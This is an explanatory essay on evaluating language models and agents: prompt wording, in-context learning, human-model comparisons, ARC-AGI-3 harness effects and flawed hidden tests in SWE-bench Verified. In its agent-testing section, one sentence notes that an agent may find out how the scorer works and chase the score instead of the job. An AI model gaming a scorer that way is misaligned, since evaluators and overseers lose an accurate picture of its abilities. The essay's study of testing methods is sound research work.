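These rules can support a limited conclusion, for example that a group of animals did no better than 55% under several suitable conditions. They can't show that a completely different kind of training would fail. Nim's case partly satisfies the first rule, because he learned some signs, but evidence from one animal in one project does not satisfy the second. The early visual tests with rats also needed support from another method before anyone could conclude that rats were poor learners.

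### The same standard for people

A tester can follow all these rules with animals or machines and still judge them unfairly by assuming that people would do well for the right reasons. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", or measuring other subjects against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Psychologists have long warned against reading human thoughts into animal behaviour, and Buckner thinks they should be just as careful not to dismiss an ability because it appears in an unfamiliar form.

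The conditions of a comparison can favour people without anyone noticing. Researchers have tested children sitting on the lap of someone they know, and chimpanzees with strangers on the other side of a plastic screen. They have also given people familiar objects and chimpanzees unfamiliar ones. If the people do better, these advantages may partly explain the difference.

Buckner finds similar problems in comparisons with deep neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. Some networks confidently label images that look meaningless to people. Critics have taken this to show that networks and people recognise images in very different ways. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can usually say that an image isn't anything. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone gave people a list of possible labels and asked them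 to guess which one the network had chosen, and they guessed with high accuracy. So at least some of the original difference may have come from the answers each was allowed to give.

Critics also point out that networks need far more examples than people, who may recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once. Buckner replies that adults have already had years of practice with writing. He argues that even an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and that the brain may replay the experience later. He estimates that those ten minutes could provide tens of thousands of training examples. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows exactly what should count as one example for a person. But counting the ten minutes as a single example is also a choice, and it makes the infant look much more efficient.

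Buckner's examples weaken particular arguments that networks don't think like people, but he doesn't claim they show that networks do. A network could still give the same answers as a person for different reasons. Enthusiasts therefore have to test whether cues or simpler rules explain a success, just as sceptics have to test whether obstacles explain a failure. People should face the same tests. If psychologists credit pigeons with an inference only if the pigeons prefer B to D without help from value transfer, they should require the same of adults who take the test without words.

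## How a prompt tells a language model what the task is

A language model can misread even a clearly written request, because it learned from text in which the same words could introduce many different tasks. Its response depends on its training, any examples in the prompt and sometimes a single verb.

### From continuing text to following instructions

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. They call the result a base model. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

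A base model continues a prompt as if it were the beginning of a document. If the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", an answer is a likely continuation, but so is another quiz question. Testers therefore usually write an unfinished sentence that the right answer would complete, such as "The capital of Australia is".

Most models that people use have had further training. Developers show the base model many requests with suitable responses, and then reward responses that people prefer or that pass a program's check. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which is much more likely to answer a question than to add another one. It also learns a format in which special markers separate the user's words from its own.

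Researchers can therefore present the same test in more than one way. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a story in which David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. A base model gets the story followed by "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge". An instruction-tuned model can instead get the question "Where does David think the wine is?", followed by the start of an answer. On average, 21 instruction-tuned models were right 62% of the time with the question and 59.4% with the unfinished sentence. The most accurate models gained nothing from the question, so using the unfinished sentence for all of them would not have misled a tester much.

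### Examples that point to a task or teach one

Testers often add worked examples to a prompt. To test whether a model can judge film reviews, they might show it several labelled "positive" or "negative" and then one without a label. Researchers call this in-context learning because the examples improve the model's answers without changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

The examples in a prompt could tell a model what the task is or teach it how to do the task. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that models did about as well when the labels in the examples were random, so that a glowing review might be labeled "negative". The models can't have learned what makes a review positive from such examples, so they must already have been able to recognize one. The reviews and labels together showed them which of their abilities to use.

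Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, in which the model picks up a new rule from the examples. They tested three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. Some prompts had correct labels and some had random ones. In others, the researchers removed all wording that hinted at the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary characters such as 0 and 1. To do well on these prompts, a model had to learn from the examples which character went with which kind of text. The researchers also changed the assignment at random from prompt to prompt, because even "0" turned out to be slightly associated with negative reviews.

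With random labels, even the smallest models did better than chance after eight examples, GPT-3 by about 10 percentage points and OPT by about 5. Larger models and extra examples brought little improvement. But with arbitrary characters as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they were given, while large ones improved with each added example. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary characters as with correct ordinary labels.

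These models are old, so the figures are little evidence of how well current ones learn. But the distinction still matters to testers, because examples that only tell a weak model what the task is may also teach a stronger model the ability being tested. A high score then doesn't show that the model had the ability beforehand. Random labels can help testers distinguish conveying the task from teaching the ability, though a model that learns well from examples may also learn from the wrong labels and do worse.

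Recognition and learning can also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities competed during a model's training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse use of examples. Pan and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that instruction tuning strengthens a model's existing associations with labels more than its ability to learn new ones. An instruction-tuned model may therefore keep to the familiar meaning of "positive" even when the examples clearly use the word differently.

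### A Bayesian account of task recognition

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that task recognition works like Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts the probabilities of competing hypotheses. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. On this view, a model has learned many tasks in training, and the examples in a prompt are evidence about which one applies. A simple version of the idea is:

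P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every task the prompt might set. The first term on the right is how likely the model is to give an answer if it takes the prompt to set a particular task. The second is how likely it is to take the prompt that way.

*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a prompt that pairs Germany with Berlin and then gives Japan without an answer. The researchers checked whether "Berlin" brought up the word "capital" inside the model. They ran similar checks with other kinds of example and found signs that the models recognised some of the tasks but not others.

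Suppose a prompt pairs Germany with Berlin as an example and ends with Australia. Berlin is both Germany's capital and its largest city, so the task could be "name the capital", which gives Canberra, or "name the largest city", which gives Sydney. Suppose also that the model assigns these tasks probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that on either task it would give the right answer 95% of the time and the other city 5% of the time. The probability that it answers "Canberra" is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%.

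The tester now adds a second example, Turkey and Ankara. Ankara is the capital, but Istanbul is larger. The model would give "Ankara" a probability of 95% if the task were capitals and 5% if it were largest cities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the capitals task rises to 0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05), or about 97%.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of "name the capital" | Probability of "name the largest city" | Probability of answering "Canberra" |
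|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Berlin | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| Germany: Berlin; Turkey: Ankara | 97% | 3% | 92% |

The model's knowledge of Australia is the same in both rows. Another model might be certain that the task is to name capitals but know the right capital only 59% of the time. With one example, the two models would get the same score. The second example would help the first model a great deal and the other hardly at all, so adding a clarifying example is one way to tell whether a model is confused about the task or doesn't know the answer.

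The formula also suggests why small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Many testers take only the model's most probable answer, which is always "Canberra" when the probability for capitals is 60%. If a change of wording lowered that probability to 45%, the answer would always be "Sydney", and the score on this question would drop from full marks to zero.

The account assumes that the model already knows every task in the sum, and that examples affect the answer only by indicating the task. The large models that learned to use arbitrary characters seem to violate both assumptions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have matched the examples to a more general pattern from their training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. This could be true, but the account is hard to test if any new rule can count as a case of a general one.

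### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

A tester who worries that a model might misunderstand a question can sometimes look at the model's probabilities instead, if its developers have made them available. To test grammar, for example, the tester could give the model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" separately and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, rather than asking it which is more correct.

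Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it directly, using three kinds of question in English and Chinese. Reading the probabilities generally revealed more knowledge than asking. A model that fails the question may still be able to tell good sentences from bad ones, but have trouble with the further step of judging two sentences and reporting the answer as "1" or "2".

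In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each of four abilities with two methods, one with heavier auxiliary demands than the other.

| Ability | Heavier demands | Lighter demands |
|---|---|---|
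| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of several given answers |
| Solving a problem with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word is likely to come next | Read the word's probability at the end of the passage |
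| Judging grammar | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one of the problems that have a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. People tend to say that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

The gap between the methods was generally smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically reliable for three of the four abilities, but not for the problems with a tempting answer. The Pythia family of models mostly didn't show the trend. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at 10 points during its training, and found that the lighter methods revealed both abilities earlier.

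The results for digit patterns and tempting answers are harder to interpret than Hu and Frank suggest. A model with no ability at the task can choose the better of two answers half the time by guessing, but it will almost never write the right answer that way. As models improve from a very low level, the gap between scores on the two methods could therefore shrink even if the harder method had never hidden any ability. The grammar results are less open to this objection, because guessing gives 50% with either method. Smaller models that were near chance when asked to compare two sentences still often gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

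### Giving people and models the same preparation

A comparison between people and models can go wrong if only the people get help with the task. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with a dispute over nested grammar. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not the nearer word "man". Longer sentences can nest one such clause inside another.

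Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, to stand in for the practice that people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

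The models may have learned something about nested sentences from the examples, as well as what the task was. This is a weak objection to Lampinen's comparison, since the people could have learned the same from their training. His result removes the evidence that people were better at the grammar itself, but it doesn't show that the models only needed to learn what the test was.

A newer project, *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tries to prevent such mismatches by converting 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format. The software produces both a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model from one file, with closely matched instructions, materials and answer options. The researchers tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

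The researchers measured how well a model's average answers predicted people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.59 on text-only experiments, while comparing people with other people gave 0.93. Unequal instructions can't easily explain so large a gap, though the same words may not convey the same task to a person and a model. The score measures resemblance to people, not accuracy. Many of the experiments ask for judgements with no correct answer, such as who is to blame for an accident, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that a model reasons badly.

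### Letter strings and the problem of counting

Sometimes people and models get similar instructions, but the task contains a step that is difficult for only one of them. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve many analogy problems as well as people can. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m".

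Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, suspected that the models had seen similar problems in training. They tested this by shuffling the alphabet. One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", the last letter has moved one place along, so "t n j r" should change to "t n j q". In harder versions, the letter moves two places. The models did much worse than with the ordinary alphabet, and both teams concluded that the models' earlier success had depended on familiar material.

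Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the shuffled alphabet tested counting as well as analogy. To solve a problem, the model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were poor at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. They didn't tell it that position mattered or ask it to use code, but it often wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions.

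GPT-4 did significantly worse than the human participants without code and about as well as them with it. Of the participants, 99 solved problems with one-place moves and 97 solved problems with two-place moves. Of the errors GPT-4 made with code, 46% followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the analogies once it knew where the letters were. But counting may not have been the whole problem, because the prompts also differed. GPT-4 without code had to give only an answer, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length first and usually did. A fairer test would have let both versions reason, or given GPT-4 the position of every letter. The researchers also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, so they could have missed a moderate difference from people.

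Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but can do so by looking back at the alphabet. This step was a small inconvenience for people but a serious obstacle for language models. A tester who judged its difficulty by how it feels to a person would probably have missed the obstacle.

### Asking which answer is likelier

A model may also have an answer but fail to commit to it. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on tests of reasoning about minds. In one, a character says something hurtful without realising it, and the subject has to judge whether the speaker knew the fact that made it hurtful. GPT-4 failed this test but succeeded when the researchers instead asked which answer was more likely.

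The original question may have led GPT-4 to look for proof, since a story seldom states outright what a character does not know. The new wording made explicit that a best guess was enough, which a person taking the test would normally assume. However, the speaker in such stories usually doesn't know, so a model that always chose "did not know" would also pass unless the tester included stories in which the speaker did know.

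### How far wording still moves scores

Studies from 2026 show that changing one verb can still have a large effect, at least on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 of these models on 192 versions of the false-belief test. In half the versions, the character is away during the move, like David in the story about the wine, and so has a false belief, while in the other half the character sees the move and has a true belief.

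The researchers also varied the sentence that the model had to complete. One version had the form "John thinks the book is in the", and the other "John goes to get the book from the". Both test whether the model can tell where John believes the book is. The table gives the share of correct answers for four sizes of one base model, OLMo 2, which had not been trained on the stories.

| Belief and wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
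|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion model chose the object's original location in 94% of the false-belief stories, where that was correct, and 81% of the true-belief stories, where it was wrong. It mostly gave the same answer whatever the character had seen, but a tester who used only "thinks" and false-belief stories would conclude that it understood the test almost perfectly. Averaged over both kinds of story, it was right 56% of the time with "thinks" and 72% with "goes to get", so "thinks" was worse overall even though it produced the model's best result. For the 7-billion model, "thinks" was better on average, by 63% to 52%.

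Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the verb is a cue to an answer. We tend to say that Alex *thinks* something when we doubt it or know it to be false, and that Alex *knows* it when it is true. A model could learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often precedes a mistake. The word "first" may have given three-year-olds a similar cue when experimenters asked where a character would look "first".

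To test this, the researchers measured how the internal activity of an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model differed between the two wordings. They added this difference to the model's activity while it processed "goes to get" versions of other stories. Accuracy rose for false beliefs and fell for true ones, much as if the sentence had contained "thinks". Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because the model's input text stayed the same.

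Trott and colleagues found the same bias when they tested 41 open-weight models on these stories. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. People also chose the original location more often after "thinks", and the size of their effect was near the middle of the models' range. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's.

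Reading a model's probabilities directly lets the tester avoid a confusing question, but the model still responds to everything else in the text. Both studies used this method, and changing "goes to get" to "thinks" still lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on true beliefs by 71 points. Trott and colleagues' change from an unfinished sentence to a question made an average difference of less than three points. A tester can't predict how much a change in wording will matter from how large it looks on the page.

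Further training did not solve the problem. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction training reduced the difficulty with false beliefs in "goes to get" versions, while additional training for reasoning made it worse. The method may partly explain the second result, because reasoning models normally write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these models apparently had to complete the sentence immediately.

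Commercial models also respond to prompts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play a game against a computer opponent between August and October 2025. The model played an employee who could work or shirk, and the opponent played an employer who could inspect or not. With the ordinary prompt, the model received the rules and the history of play and made a choice. The other prompt required it to predict the employer's move before choosing.

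| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 did much worse than people, but when it had to predict its opponent's move first, its payoff was not reliably different from theirs. The new prompt plausibly brought out an ability to anticipate the opponent in GPT-4.1, but Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were worse than guesses. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by changing the pattern of play.

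The researchers tested GPT-5 only with the ordinary prompt, because it already reasons before it answers. It averaged 26.6, which was also not reliably different from people's scores. Such models may have less need for a prompt that tells them to think ahead. But one game is limited evidence, and newer models have since replaced all four.

### Whether an ability counts if it needs special wording

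Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers too often treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability. They call this "auxiliary oversight", and think it comes from judging models by what is easy for people. Researchers are usually quicker to suspect that a model has passed a test without having the ability than that it has failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so that the word doesn't presuppose humanlike knowledge.

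A misleading prompt is only one of the obstacles they have in mind. A model may also do too little computation before it answers. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times, had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same prompt, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. A third obstacle is interference from memorised answers. Small models trained on a kind of arithmetic can develop a general method that works, but memorised answers may still disrupt it until further training removes them.

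They also object to a bias they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it works differently from a person. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add in any useful sense, because it will fail on new sums. But if a model has learned a method that works on new sums, it shouldn't matter whether people use the same one.

A critic could accept all this and still object that an ability is of limited use if it appears only with special wording. Someone who relies on a model to judge what a colleague knows will not phrase every request as an experimenter would. If the model goes wrong whenever a sentence contains "thinks", its success with other wording is of little help to that person.

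This objection is reasonable if the tester wants to know how well the model will work for ordinary users. It is weaker if the tester wants to know what the model can do at all, because one person can find a wording that works and share it. We also don't usually apply the objection to people. Kpelle adults sorted objects into the expected groups only after an experimenter asked how a fool would do it, but nobody should have concluded from this that their ability to sort by category was of little use.

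It is harder to tell whether the special wording reveals an ability or supplies the answer. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model for the mechanisms involved, but testers often can't do this, and it takes a lot of work when they can. A simpler check is to use questions whose right answers differ. OLMo 2's 94% on false beliefs fails this check, because the wording that produced it also pushed the model towards the wrong answer for true beliefs. GPT-4's success with shuffled alphabets does better, since the correct string changes with every problem and a fixed preference would not explain the success.

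Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which researchers should credit a model with an understanding of other minds only if it does equally well with true and false beliefs. Requiring good performance on both is sensible, but requiring equal performance is too strict. Adults find the true-belief versions of these stories somewhat harder than the false-belief ones, and the word "thinks" biases them too. The people in Trott and colleagues' comparison would also have failed this standard.

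## Agent tests that state no task, or score something unstated

In the stories about the wine and the book, the model had a clear sentence to complete, even if changing one verb changed its answer. AI agents, models that take a series of actions to get something done, are often tested with less instruction. The tester may state no goal, or may describe a job and then score requirements that the description omits. An agent may also find out how the scorer works and pursue the score instead of the job.

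### A game with no stated goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of games that an agent must play without knowing the rules or the objective. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. It then sees the new grid. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers use no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

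The prompt states that the agent is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action, but not what counts as winning. The agent has to try actions, see what changes and guess which arrangement of the grid will end the level. A pigeon in its first training session is in a similar position, except that it gets grain for every correct peck, while the agent learns it was right only when it completes a level.

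ARC Prize also tested people without task-specific instructions. It paid them a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

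When too few people solved a game, the designers watched replays to see where players got stuck, which often pointed to unclear mechanics, and revised the game. This is sensible design, but it means they adjusted the games until people could work out what to do, and did not do the same for models. A few participants also apparently misunderstood how they would earn money, so they rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions.

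The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level, and ARC Prize limits the extra credit for beating it. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it would score 10%.

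The prompt doesn't mention that extra actions lower the score. An agent that took "win" to mean "win eventually" could explore freely and lose most of the marks, much like an Army Beta recruit who worked slowly and carefully. The human participants' bonus also depended on solving games, not on saving moves, so the comparison seems fairly even on this point.

In the April 2026 revision of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score at release, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. These models may still have worked out something about the games. With five levels per game, an agent would score 0.5% if it completed only the first level of every game and took about 3.7 times as many actions as people did.

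### What people bring to an unexplained game

People bring prior knowledge to an unexplained game. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told participants to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal. They then redrew the game to hide different kinds of information without changing its underlying structure, and gave each version to 120 new people.

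| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, so that the real objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues hidden, along with those to platforms and ladders | About 20 minutes |

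Nearly everyone who played the original reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. The order suggests what the players thought they had to do more directly than the times do. In the hardest version, many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a simpler game to a learning program with no prior knowledge of the world. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, made no significant difference to the program's performance. But the program needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the way such programs process images.

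ARC-AGI-3 leaves out keys and doors but deliberately keeps what its designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, move and collide. Dubey and colleagues found that a general expectation about objects helped players more than recognising particular ones, so people can still draw on a good deal of useful prior knowledge in ARC-AGI-3. A model that fails may be able to learn a new rule but lack these expectations, which would still be a real limitation.

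Expectations can also mislead people. In another game, 30 participants saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much as they did. The players could easily have explored for rewards but assumed the goal was to reach the princess.

### What the model remembers between moves

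A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that feeds it the task, manages its memory and passes on its actions. Some of the improvement since March 2026 came from better models and some from changes to the harness.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on 24 July, the highest score on the test at the time. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort, "high", so it might have scored better at a higher setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI looked into why.

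GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. After every move, the harness discarded this reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again before the next move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed the set-up so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

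The standard prompt stated that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but not that its private reasoning would disappear. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that retain their reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol may not have realised that it needed to write fuller notes. If so, some of its errors came from misunderstanding the test conditions rather than the games.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score. The Decoder reports ARC Prize's reply that it uses a standard set-up, without settings specific to one company, to keep comparisons fair. By September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its private reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives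 these scores on games that the public cannot see:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

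As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter only lets the model keep and condense its own earlier work, and doesn't supply strategies for the games. The gap between the two harnesses therefore looks like the effect of an auxiliary demand. With the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down, and it may understand a game well but leave something important out of its notes. So 62.7% probably underestimates Astra's ability to discover an unstated goal. Human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably gives the model conditions closer to theirs.

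ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it values one interface for every company's models. This position is reasonable if keeping good notes is part of what the test should measure. But the same interface can be harder for some models than for others if their developers trained them to manage memory differently.

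The case against harnesses that people design for particular games is stronger, because the score may come from the designers' own insight. In ARC Prize's example, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0.0% on another game with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The example does not clearly support this, because neither game is among the three that ARC Prize lists as the designers' targets, so the harness may have carried over to one new game and not to another.

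Anyone can tailor a harness to the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on them, and ARC Prize released a harness that reaches 100% by replaying human moves. A public score alone is therefore weak evidence about a model.

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, but with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says that once the best models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. This suggests that most of the difficulty lay in working out the task rather than carrying it out. In most tests, a tester would have reason to discount failures to work out the task, but ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability.

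A near-perfect score could still overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data, deliberately or not, prepared models for the earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A Gemini 3 model used those tests' numerical code for colours though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Developers could also train a model on many games like ARC-AGI-3, so that it had already learned what sort of goal to look for. ARC Prize's results don't show that OpenAI did this with Astra. But ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

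ARC Prize's *Results* include several more high scores from November 2026: 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the same month, a model named Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which gives worked examples of each rule, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It may be able to infer a rule from examples but not discover a goal through play, or it may have had trouble keeping track of what it had learned. We would need its scores on more than one harness to distinguish these explanations. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, which reports agent tests from 2026, counts a change to the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game as a new environment, even when the underlying task is the same. A sensible extension would be to treat each harness as a separate test.

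### Hidden tests that ask for more than the instructions

A programming test usually states a task, but the scorer may require something the statement leaves out. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a description of a problem in an open-source program, along with the code as it was before people fixed it, and writes its own fix. The fix must then pass all of the scorer's tests, which the model has not seen. Some check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

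Some of the original SWE-bench descriptions were vague and some of the tests were too specific, so OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 problems and in 2024 published a selection of 500, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws survived this review. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required unnecessary details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description.

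One of the flawed problems concerns a mathematical function that looks for values of *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Suppose *n* is 5, *a* is 289 and *p* is 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, it leaves a remainder of 0, and so does 0⁵. The function should therefore have included 0 among its answers, but it didn't. The model's task, as described, is to correct this, which it can do by adding 0 whenever *a* is divisible by *p*.

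The original fix dealt with three issues, one of which was that the function didn't work when *p* is not prime. The description covers only the missing 0, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing 0 correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

In another problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check whether its solution works.

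The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score OpenAI cites is 80.9%. Faulty tests may therefore account for much of the apparent room for improvement. SWE-bench Verified probably understates the programming ability of a model that has never seen the solutions.

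Some models, however, had learned the missing instructions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly request, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the program's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for at least some problems. These models' scores could therefore overstate how well they would do on new work.

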